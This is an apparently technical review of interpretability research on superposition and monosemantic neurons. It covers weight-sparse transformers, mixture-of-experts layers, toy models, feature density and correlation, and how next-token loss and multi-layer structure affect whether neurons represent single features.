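Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. Concepts were often spread over several units that also did other work, though much less so than in dense models. Even the bracket circuit is more complicated than the researchers' explanation of it. The 6 channels in that explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and 59 units they left out have 1,217. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any model, or that their models are still too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of units, compared with millions in a typical large sparse autoencoder.

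One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other type. These tests are preliminary and used four-layer models. The researchers also propose training weight-sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models.

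### Whether a single weight has a single role

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may have other uses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether one short description can cover a weight's role across the whole data distribution.

They set a single MLP weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule, for instance, was that the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and computed

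recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

Here *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and *L*ᵣ the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and keeping it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.00006, recovery is 0.85. A good rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75, and keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply must give a recovery of at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that always applied could pass the first test.

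They tested four models: Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse model that Drori had trained on simple stories, a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's sparse one, and the dense Pythia-70M. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a good rule. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples of text must be reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

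| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract on the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the single new sample. The strict test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap. For Drori's pair, the best-controlled comparison, the sparse rate is about six times the dense one. The two models in that pair have the same architecture but may not have the same loss.

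The dense models may also be at a disadvantage because they spread each function over many weights. Removing one weight then changes the loss so little that noise can hide its role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim partly address this by comparing weights whose removal has similar effects on the loss, and the sparse models still did better. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change how the four models ranked.

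These rates could understate monosemanticity because the rules mostly refer to the current token and its neighbours, so they miss weights that depend on the meaning of a passage. The rates could also overstate it, because a rule may list several unrelated tokens, and a weight can then pass without having a single meaning that a person would recognise. One rule, for example, checked whether a token was among the fragments "th", "ode" and "b".

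In one clear case from the model of Gao and colleagues, a neuron fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The rules for these weights distinguish kinds of number, such as one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects on the loss passed the strict test. Most nonzero weights still have no reliable description, and the claim that the great majority of parameters are interpretable depends on counting the zero weights.

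A readable circuit can also be unfaithful, meaning that it can do the task alone but does not work the way the full model does. Drori raised this possibility in the 2026 post that presented the story models, "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding other units at their average activation is an imperfect check for faithfulness, and that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter one.

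### Expert layers in toy models

A mixture-of-experts layer is another way to add neurons. It replaces one MLP layer with many separate ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many experts are active, so a model can have many more neurons without needing much more computation per token. Many of the largest language models already have such layers.

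There is a theoretical reason to expect less polysemantic neurons in expert layers. Elhage and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that sharing neurons between features saves compute in a dense layer, because a neuron there takes compute even when its feature is absent. If a layer used compute only for features that are present, giving each feature its own neuron would take no extra compute. Expert layers partly meet this condition.

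*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested it by dividing Elhage and colleagues' compression model into experts. Each network had 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total.

| Design | Dimensions per expert | Active experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | not applicable |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

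The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts stayed close to one feature per dimension. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every feature density, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that expert layers may improve interpretability without sacrificing performance. But in this experiment, the networks with experts had less superposition at least partly because they represented fewer features, as happened with an L1 penalty on activations.

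The experiment is also weak evidence about how sparse the routing should be, because the share of active experts is nearly the same in all three designs (between 20 and 25 percent). The measure is ambiguous when several experts are active, because it divides by the number of active experts and the paper describes its weighting of experts in two ways that would give different totals. The comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network avoids this problem because only one expert is active at a time.

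A smaller set of experiments comes closer to adding width with little extra computation. Chaudhari and colleagues used models with two or three features and one active expert, and added experts while keeping the size of the active part fixed. The average loss fell and the experts generally had less superposition than the dense network, but training became less stable.

Neither experiment shows that expert layers make individual neurons monosemantic. The hidden dimensions have no activation function, and Chaudhari and colleagues define "more monosemantic" as having less superposition. By that definition, even the rotated French-and-dog pair would count as monosemantic.

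Starting values matter here too. In 100 networks with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly when the router had ordinary starting values. That number fell to 335 when the starting values assigned ten particular features to each expert. Experts mainly gave clean representations to the important features among those they started with. An experimenter could not assign unknown features this way in a language model.

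Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that enough experts can remove superposition completely if the number of features active at once is limited. Their construction uses one expert for every possible combination of features. With 100 features and at most five active at once, this takes about 75 million experts, so the construction works in principle but is not a practical way to build a model.

Other researchers have designed expert layers to make language models more interpretable. Monet (2024) greatly increased the number of experts so that developers could edit a model's abilities by switching experts on or off. MoE-X (2025) combined wide ReLU experts with a sparsity-aware router to reduce polysemanticity. Chaudhari and colleagues regard both as architectural changes that leave open how experts represent features.

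### Expert neurons in language models

The broadest comparison of existing models is *The Expert Strikes Back* by Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026). They studied 12 language models, some with expert layers and some without, and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect the concept, the model probably has a neuron dedicated to it, or at least one that responds to it clearly.

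Expert neurons did better for nearly every concept, and the advantage was largest with a single neuron. Total size did not seem to explain the advantage, since OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo model with 7 billion. Models with sparser routing also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 percent of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates 25 percent.

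These results are consistent with the toy experiments, but the method favours expert layers. Herbst and colleagues began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, then tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If the router works as intended, an expert for LaTeX receives mostly LaTeX tokens. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. A classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 when half of the tokens contain the concept, but 0.95 when 90 percent do. An expert could therefore get a high score even if none of its neurons distinguished the concept from anything else.

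The researchers also reported the best expert for each concept. In a model that activates 6 percent of its experts, an average expert would receive about 300 of the 5,000 tokens, and the test would use about 75 of those 300. Picking the best of many experts on such small samples tends to overstate performance. Both problems get worse as routing becomes sparser, so they could produce part of the reported trend.

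Like circuit size, the test can miss a neuron's unrelated uses, because it checks for a neuron that represents a given concept without checking whether that neuron also represents others. Restricting the test to routed tokens makes such misses more likely. The restriction is reasonable if the aim is to understand what the neuron does in use, since the neuron is inactive on all other tokens. But the router then separates some of the inputs that a monosemantic neuron in a dense model would have to separate itself.

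Herbst and colleagues then propose interpreting each expert as a whole. They gave a language model the 20 texts on which an expert contributed most to the residual stream, asked it for a one-sentence label, and had a second model use the label to recognise other texts. For most experts in the three models they labelled, the F1 score was above 0.8. Some labels were narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the rules of role-playing games.

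They also wrote new sentences that should activate particular experts. The chosen expert was usually among the largest contributors to the predicted word. When a sentence was meant for a different expert, the router did not select the chosen expert at all in about 80 percent of cases. These tests are better evidence than the labels, which come only from the strongest examples. An expert can have a clear overall purpose while its individual neurons remain polysemantic.

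The models behind all of this evidence differ in training data and many design choices, as well as in their expert layers. A controlled test would train a dense model and several expert models on the same text to the same loss, with equal compute per token where possible. The evaluators would then rebalance the tokens after routing and test the dense model's neurons on the same tokens.

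## Natural feature distributions and long training

The toy experiments use data much simpler than text. In the standard network of Jermyn and colleagues, all 512 features are equally common and occur independently, and the experimenters have the complete list. In text, some features are millions of times as common as others, many tend to occur together, and nobody has a complete list. The toy networks also train until well after the loss has levelled off, whereas a language model's loss is usually still falling when training ends.

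### How many features are active at once

Jermyn and colleagues varied the feature density, with 512 features and 64 inputs held fixed. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked at a density of about 1/32. The table also lists the typical size of the interference, estimated as before from random overlaps between feature directions.

| Feature density | Active features, on average | Typical interference | Monosemantic neurons |
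|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 | 0.20 | many (the standard setting) |
| 1/32 | 16 | 0.29 | the most |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.58 | falling, with most features about to become polysemantic |
| 1/4 | 128 | 0.82 | almost none |

A feature's strength is at most 1. When typical interference is 0.82, a threshold high enough to block it also blocks almost every real feature, so a neuron tuned to a single feature is of little use.

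Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements, gives a more general explanation. Suppose *k* features are active and have already been identified. Finding their strengths from 64 inputs means solving 64 equations for *k* unknowns, which is impossible in general once *k* exceeds 64. Identifying the active features takes further measurements. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, a width proportional to *k* log(*N*/*k*) is enough for *N* features if the decoder searches for the sparsest explanation of each input. A single linear map that must work for every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to *k*². A layer of ReLU neurons is neither kind of decoder, so these formulas give only a rough idea of its limit.

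Jermyn and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate that their network changes from exact to approximate recovery at around 64 active features, though the transition they saw there was gradual.

The number of monosemantic neurons also fell at densities below 1/32, but this seems to be a side effect of the bias method. Each feature appears less often, so the network learns it more slowly, and the negative biases have mostly decayed before much learning happens. Slowing the decay restored many of the monosemantic neurons.

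In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, sparser features make neurons more polysemantic. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which Elhage and colleagues count as support for their model because the features there are probably very sparse. Their result is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns a network with two neurons per feature, because their network has too few neurons. Low density lets features share scarce neurons with little interference, but when there are enough neurons, it mainly reduces the interference in their inputs. The low density of features in text therefore helps the toy interventions only if the layer has spare neurons.

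### Where language models lie

Estimates of feature density in language models usually come from sparse autoencoders. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called a crosscoder, which describes several checkpoints of one model with one shared set of features. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features for a middle layer of Pythia-160M, which is 768 dimensions wide. The crosscoders had roughly 50 to 120 features active on an average token, which would give the largest one a density of about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 800.

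The next table compares these numbers with those for the toy network. The last column gives *k* ln(*N*/*k*) divided by the width, following the compressed-sensing formula for sparse decoders.

| Network | Active features per dimension | *k* ln(*N*/*k*) divided by width |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, density 1/64 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Toy, density 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Toy, density 1/8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160M, 50 active | 0.07 | 0.49 |
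| Pythia-160M, 120 active | 0.16 | 1.05 |

The language model is about as sparse as the standard toy network by the simple ratio. The logarithm puts it somewhat closer to the limit, because picking 120 features out of 98,304 is harder than picking 16 out of 512, but it is still well below the point where the toy network switches to polysemantic neurons.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The researcher chooses the total number of features before training the crosscoder, and the strength of the sparsity penalty largely determines how many are active. The crosscoders also left roughly 10 percent or more of the variance in the activations unexplained, which could contain many weak features. If 500 to 1,200 features were active at once in Pythia-160M, that would be 0.65 to 1.6 per dimension, a range in which the toy network is in or past its transition.

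Larger models are even harder to compare with toy models. Ge and colleagues used a dictionary of only 32,768 features for Pythia-6.9B, which has a width of 4,096. The larger model presumably represents more features than the smaller one, so its smaller dictionary mostly reflects how much compute it takes to train crosscoders.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that between 15 and 34 autoencoder features in GPT-2 fired regularly for an average ambiguous word, depending on the layer and the size of the autoencoder. Ait Hou and Hwa counted only features that fired in more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one of the word's senses, so the count leaves out most features that depend on the rest of the passage.

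### Common and rare features

Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks in which the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature was proportional to *i*^(−1.1), to imitate Zipf's law for word frequencies. The most common of the 512 features was about 950 times as common as the rarest. Higher learning rates still produced more monosemantic neurons, and negative starting biases produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested.

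Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these networks kept gaining monosemantic neurons after the loss levelled off because they were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss. The power law supports this explanation, since the 256 rarest features, half the total, account for only about 7 percent of all activations. A network could ignore all of them and still have a fairly low loss.

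The imbalance would be larger in a language model. If the same law held for a million features, the most common would activate 4 million times as often as the rarest, and the rarer 500,000 would account for about 2 percent of activations. If one model represented far more rare features than another, the difference would hardly show in a matched-loss comparison, but it might determine how many neurons each model has left for other features.

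How often a rare feature appears during training also matters. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appeared about 30,000 times. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, it would appear 2 million times. If language models behave like the toy network, longer training should give more of these features their own neurons, as long as some neurons are still free. If none are free, a feature learned late has to share a neuron or displace another feature.

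Rare features are also harder to separate from interference. In the toy network, interference falls when all features become rarer together, but in text, common features still interfere with rare ones. Suppose typical interference is 0.2, as in the standard toy network, and a neuron for a rare feature has a threshold of 0.8. Interference alone exceeds this threshold on about 0.003 percent of inputs. A feature with a density of 1/10,000 and a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1 exceeds it on only about 0.002 percent. Even at this high threshold, the neuron would fire more often on other features than on its own.

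The toy network cannot solve this problem because its input projection is fixed. A transformer could make a rare feature's vector longer, or give it a direction that overlaps little with those of common features. Results from a network with a fixed random input projection may therefore understate how well transformers handle rare features.

### Features that occur together

The error from an overlap depends on how often the two features occur together. Suppose the features "December" and "Christmas" are each present in 10 percent of passages with strength 1, and a layer has one dimension for both. If the layer stores them with opposite signs, both are lost whenever they occur together. If it stores both with the same sign and a weight of 1/√2, reading them out with the same weight gives the average of the two values for each feature. That average is correct when both are present and off by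 one half for each feature when only one is.

Let *p* be the probability that each feature is present and *q* the probability that both are. Storing the two features with opposite signs gives an expected squared error of 2*q*, storing them with the same sign gives *p* − *q*, and storing only one gives *p*.

| How often Christmas is present when December is | Opposite signs | Same sign | Only one stored |
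|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% (independent) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Always | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Above one third, the same sign is better than opposite signs. The overlap then helps, because December is evidence for Christmas.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found this effect with real word statistics. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input lists which of these words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A network with the same design as Elhage and colleagues' compression model encodes the list in a much smaller layer and then reconstructs it.

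The network often used correlations between words. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very poorly. In 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction, because the band members' surnames and other related words raised the output for "Beatles". A negative bias and a ReLU suppressed false positives when those words appeared without "Beatles".

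Some words relied on correlations more than others. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, even though their directions overlapped. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. As the number of dimensions increased, the directions for the months of the year moved towards right angles, followed by those for Roman numerals.

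Correlation also changes the expected effect of weight decay. With independent features, strong decay makes a toy network drop rare features, and the remaining ones overlap less. But Prieto and colleagues found that decay made related words cluster more closely. They explain that filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a vector of length about 1 for each word, so the sum of squared weights is close to the number of words represented. A linear scheme that exploits correlations needs a sum equal only to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the ReLU scheme needs a sum of up to 10,000 and the linear scheme needs 800, so decay favours overlaps between words that occur together.

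This network has no activation function on its hidden layer, so the results concern overlapping directions rather than polysemantic neurons. If MLP neurons use correlations in the same way, many will respond to groups of related features. A neuron that responds to both December and Christmas would score badly on the toy measure, but a human rater might well accept it as a neuron for the winter holidays. An intervention that separated the two features would improve the score but could make predictions worse.

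The toy score tests features one at a time, so it could also miss what a neuron does. A neuron that works like the reconstruction of "Beatles" would barely respond to its own feature unless related words appeared in the same input.

Correlations help less in separating unrelated features, which are the main obstacle to interpretation when they share a neuron. Most unrelated features seldom occur together, so they interfere little with each other. An intervention could therefore separate pairs of related features, which people can understand anyway, and leave the most confusing neurons unchanged.

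Next-token training may also produce overlaps between words that seldom occur together. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) used a simplified mathematical model and synthetic data, and found that training arranges words by the contexts they can follow. "Monday" and "Tuesday" would then have similar directions because they fit into the same sentences, even if they never appear in the same passage. The toy networks' independent features have no such structure.

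### Features without a fixed list

"One neuron per feature" is a clear goal only if the number of features is fixed. As a model or an autoencoder grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones (feature splitting). Researchers have trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on the same 512-neuron layer. One direction for that layer fires on the word "the", mainly in writing about materials science, and makes next tokens such as "magnetic" more likely. It could be a single feature or a combination of two broader ones, "the" and "materials science".

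This weakens the case for wider layers. The toy network always has 512 features, so adding neurons always raises the number of neurons per feature. A language model with wider layers may represent more, finer features, so the ratio may hardly change. The neurons could still become easier to understand, because "text about poodles" and "text about terriers" are both clear descriptions. But no width is sure to give every feature its own neuron.

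Nested features cause a further problem for measurement. To measure a neuron's response to "poodle" alone, an experimenter would need text in which "poodle" is active and "dog" is not, and no such text exists. An L1 penalty on activations could also favour a poodle neuron that carries all the information about dogs that later layers use, since one active neuron incurs a smaller penalty than two. A second neuron would then fire for every breed except poodles, so both neurons would have short descriptions but neither would represent "dog".

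Some features are quantities, which makes counting them even harder. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one city to another among the 1,000 most populous American cities. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear readout fitted on some of the cities could recover the positions of others. When the researchers kept only the directions in the network's internal representation that encoded the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22 percent. One could count 1,000 features, one per city, or two, latitude and longitude. A neuron that responds to latitude fires for hundreds of cities, so it looks highly polysemantic on the first count and monosemantic on the second.

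Extra capacity also doesn't always divide features where people would. In Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison, a larger autoencoder separated word senses no better than a smaller one, and in one layer of GPT-2 the share of active units that did not distinguish the senses rose from 18 to 22 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons clearly separated the two senses. The autoencoder unit with the label about intensifying adjectives responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", so describing it by a single word would also be too narrow.

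Feature splitting can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow, based on 1,000 random neurons from each of six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, the study picks the category with the highest average score on Wang and colleagues' measure of rare, strong activity. It then compares scores on that category with those on all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The categories are broad, such as natural languages and programming languages.

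If French makes up 1 percent of the inputs, a neuron that fires on all French text and nothing else has a statistic of 0.99. Suppose a larger model has a neuron for French legal text, which is a tenth of all French text. That neuron fires on 10 percent of French inputs and 0.1 percent of all inputs, so its statistic is about 0.10. It is just as specialised as the first neuron, but it looks much less monosemantic because the list of features includes French and not French legal text. Some of the reported decline with model size may come from such finer features.

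### Whether an effect of the starting values can last

Negative starting biases and chance collisions matter in a finished language model only if their effects survive the rest of training. Jermyn and colleagues' toy runs give some reason to think they could, because networks with the same loss had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons long after the loss levelled off.

However, the widest networks and those with power-law frequencies were still gaining monosemantic neurons. The published counts do not show which neurons these were. Rare features may have taken over only unused neurons, which could have left the earlier solution intact, or polysemantic neurons may have changed too. A language model may never reach this stage, because its loss keeps falling slowly for as long as developers normally train it.

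Most available studies of language-model checkpoints track words or learned directions rather than neurons. Ge and colleagues examined 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized network. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Around step 1,000, most feature directions also turned sharply, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. After that they rotated slowly, and the final directions still clearly resembled those from just after the turn. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, a feature that formed at step 1,000 must have lasted almost to the end of training to exceed 60 percent.

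This turn is a reason to doubt that chance collisions at initialisation have much influence in language models. If a feature's direction in the residual stream changes almost completely by step 1,000, it may no longer matter which neuron had the largest starting weight for it. A collision could still happen by chance later, but the state of the network after the turn would then be its cause, and different starting weights might not prevent it.

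A negative bias does not depend on the direction of any particular feature, so it could still work after the turn if it lasted until the features formed. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features that depend on wider context or on a repeated sequence of tokens appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or about 20 to 200 billion tokens into training. With the decay settings considered earlier for an OLMo-type model, the bias shift would shrink to the size of a typical input after about 8 billion tokens. If features form at similar times in that model, the shift would be in place for many early features but would have largely decayed before most of the later ones formed.

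Word representations also take a long time to settle. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), they levelled off only after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and at about 2 trillion in the newer model OLMo3. Grammatical word forms settled much earlier in both. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) finds that linguistic structure stabilises early while the embeddings continue to change rapidly. Stable relations between words therefore don't imply that the directions reaching an MLP neuron are stable. If those directions keep changing, the neuron's weights have to change with them, and some neurons may lose their original features.

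The room for features may also change during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the representations of Pythia and OLMo models effectively use. The number fell quickly at first and then went through two further phases, without a steady trend. Very unequal token frequencies and a layer much narrower than the vocabulary can produce this pattern, so most toy data, with its simple frequencies, may leave out something important about training. An intervention could look more effective in one phase than in another.

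Random starting conditions seem to have a lasting effect on which neurons represent which features, since Gurnee and colleagues found few shared neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. But such models could assign features to completely different neurons and still have the same number of polysemantic neurons, which is what the toy-model interventions are supposed to change.

Weight decay could slowly remove an initial advantage for monosemantic solutions. If a monosemantic and a polysemantic solution have the same loss but the polysemantic one has smaller weights, decay favours the polysemantic one throughout training. The network may then drift towards it if a path connects the two. The toy runs provide little evidence about this because Jermyn and colleagues applied decay only to the biases and switched it off halfway through. Correlated features make this drift more plausible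 because decay strengthened the overlaps between related words in Prieto and colleagues' network.

An experimenter could measure how long the effect lasts by training two small language models, one with negative starting biases and one without. The experimenter would rate neurons from both models just after the early turn, after the biases have decayed, and at several much later points where the models have equal loss. If the difference shrinks steadily after the biases have decayed, a longer run would probably erase it. Ratings taken only at the end of a short run could not show this trend.

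## Next-token loss and many layers

Almost all the toy networks minimise squared error, while a language model minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A language model also has many layers, so its features have to pass from one layer to the next. Either difference could keep a toy-model intervention from working in a language model.

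### How next-token loss can favour mixed neurons

Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to train language models without superposition. They expected such models to predict much worse, but thought even an impractical one would be very useful for research. After several attempts, including the models in which only one neuron can be active at a time, they concluded the approach was not viable and turned to sparse autoencoders. They argue that it failed because a model often gets a lower cross-entropy from a neuron that represents several features ambiguously than from one that represents a single feature clearly and ignores the rest.

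They illustrate this with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on a quarter of the inputs and assigns equal probability to three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the average loss is ln 2, which is lower.

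The table also gives the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It includes a larger case with 100 equally common features and ten neurons, exactly one of which fires on each input.

| Arrangement | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 features: the neuron fires on A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4 features: the neuron fires on A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 features: nine neurons have one feature each, the tenth has 91 | 4.10 | 0.90 |
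| 100 features: every neuron has ten | 2.30 | 0.90 |

Squared error is the same for the clean and the mixed arrangement in both cases. An even guess among *g* tokens has a squared error of 1 − 1/*g*, which never exceeds 1, so a model loses little by lumping 91 features together instead of ten. The cross-entropy of the same guess is ln *g*, which keeps growing as *g* increases.

When the features differ in frequency, the neuron that minimizes squared error can differ from the one that minimizes cross-entropy. If A, B, C and D make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of inputs, squared error is lowest when the neuron fires on A alone (0.37, compared with 0.40 for A and D). Cross-entropy is lowest when it fires on A and D (0.59, compared with 0.61 for A alone).

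In this setting, a neuron lowers the cross-entropy most when it fires on half of all inputs. A feature that common would have its own neuron, but most features of text are rare. A neuron that fires on one feature present in 0.1 percent of inputs lowers the loss by 0.008, while one that fires on ten such features lowers it by 0.056, seven times as much.

The arithmetic proves the claim only for this example. Bricken and colleagues believe more generally that training on cross-entropy usually favors mixed neurons, even when sparsity rules out superposition. They base this belief on the same reasoning and on experiments, which they describe in a few sentences without reporting counts of polysemantic neurons or loss values.

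The example also depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons for the four features, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero. The argument therefore shows that forcing activations to be sparse does not make up for having too few neurons. It does not apply to the standard network of Jermyn and colleagues, which has two neurons per feature. It also does not rule out partial gains, since the SoLU models were trained on cross-entropy and still had more neurons that raters could interpret, at about the same loss.

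The switch from squared error to cross-entropy weakens the case for transfer if language models have more features than neurons. When a monosemantic and a polysemantic solution have the same squared error, the initial bias can determine which one the network reaches. Under cross-entropy, the polysemantic solution may have the lower loss, and training would then work against the intervention. An experimenter could test this with little compute by giving the toy network a next-token version of its task and repeating the bias experiment with more features than neurons.

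### From a clean neuron to a later layer

A feature that has its own neuron still has to reach the layers that use it. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their circuit includes a neuron in layer 5 that responds to various places in Texas and a neuron in layer 21 that they assign to a group for Texas itself. A simplified route between the two has four steps.

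1. The neuron in layer 5 fires on the word "Dallas".
2. The MLP layer multiplies this activation by the neuron's output weights, a list of 4,096 numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream. Every coordinate of the stream may change a little, and none of them stands for Texas.
3. An attention head copies some of this information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer. The head reads the stream through a much narrower space and writes what it has read back in a new direction.
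4. The neuron in layer 21 takes weighted sums of the stream at that position. It picks up the signal for Texas, along with part of everything else that earlier layers have written there.

The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space of that size overlap by about 1/64. If 1,000 other contributions of equal strength are present, their overlaps with the Texas direction add up to about √1,000/64, or half the strength of the signal. Both neurons could be perfectly monosemantic while the features between them are in superposition.

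The toy network of Jermyn and colleagues has only one hidden layer. In a language model, later layers use the output of earlier layers, so an error in one layer can carry over to the next.

Arora and colleagues also provide evidence that the residual coordinates are much more mixed than the neurons. On subject-verb agreement, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of the same MLP layers, which are expressed in residual stream coordinates. They point out that earlier circuit studies compared sparse autoencoders with those outputs. This probably explains in part why the circuits that Marks and colleagues found without autoencoders were so large.

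Features can also mix in attention. In the simplest design, a head compares two short lists of numbers, one from the current position and one from an earlier position, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Rotating both lists in the same way leaves the sum unchanged, so the individual entries have no special status, just as in the residual stream. The whole head is a more natural unit, but the same head may match brackets in code and link pronouns to names in a novel. Changing MLP biases or activation functions doesn't directly address mixing in either the entries or the heads.

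### Connections that help and connections that harm

The most detailed study of mixing between units comes from Anthropic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons.

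They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder because the neurons in such models tend to be polysemantic. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, and this one's 4,096 features replace the neurons. For each pair of units, they then multiplied together the matrices between the two. Each product, called a virtual weight, is the direct effect of the first unit on the second wherever the first is active. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times as many as it has parameters.

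The direct path from input tokens to output tokens has 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, or about 17 million, but the two matrices that determine them have about 2 million parameters, so the model cannot set all the weights independently. As a result, some pairs of tokens end up with strong connections only because of how the model represents other tokens.

For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest. The model still predicts "E" because every path scores it fairly high.

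Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the predicted probabilities, and its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. For a weight that adds *a* to the score of an output token with probability *p*, removing it changes the loss on one prediction by

ln(1 − *p*(1 − *e*^(−*a*))) + *a*, if that token comes next, and by the logarithm alone if it does not.

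When *a* = 2 and the token is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by only 0.0009 if other paths hold the token's probability down to 0.001, compared with 0.19 if the probability is 0.2. A large weight can therefore be almost harmless when other paths suppress the token. This happened with "utions", whose weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

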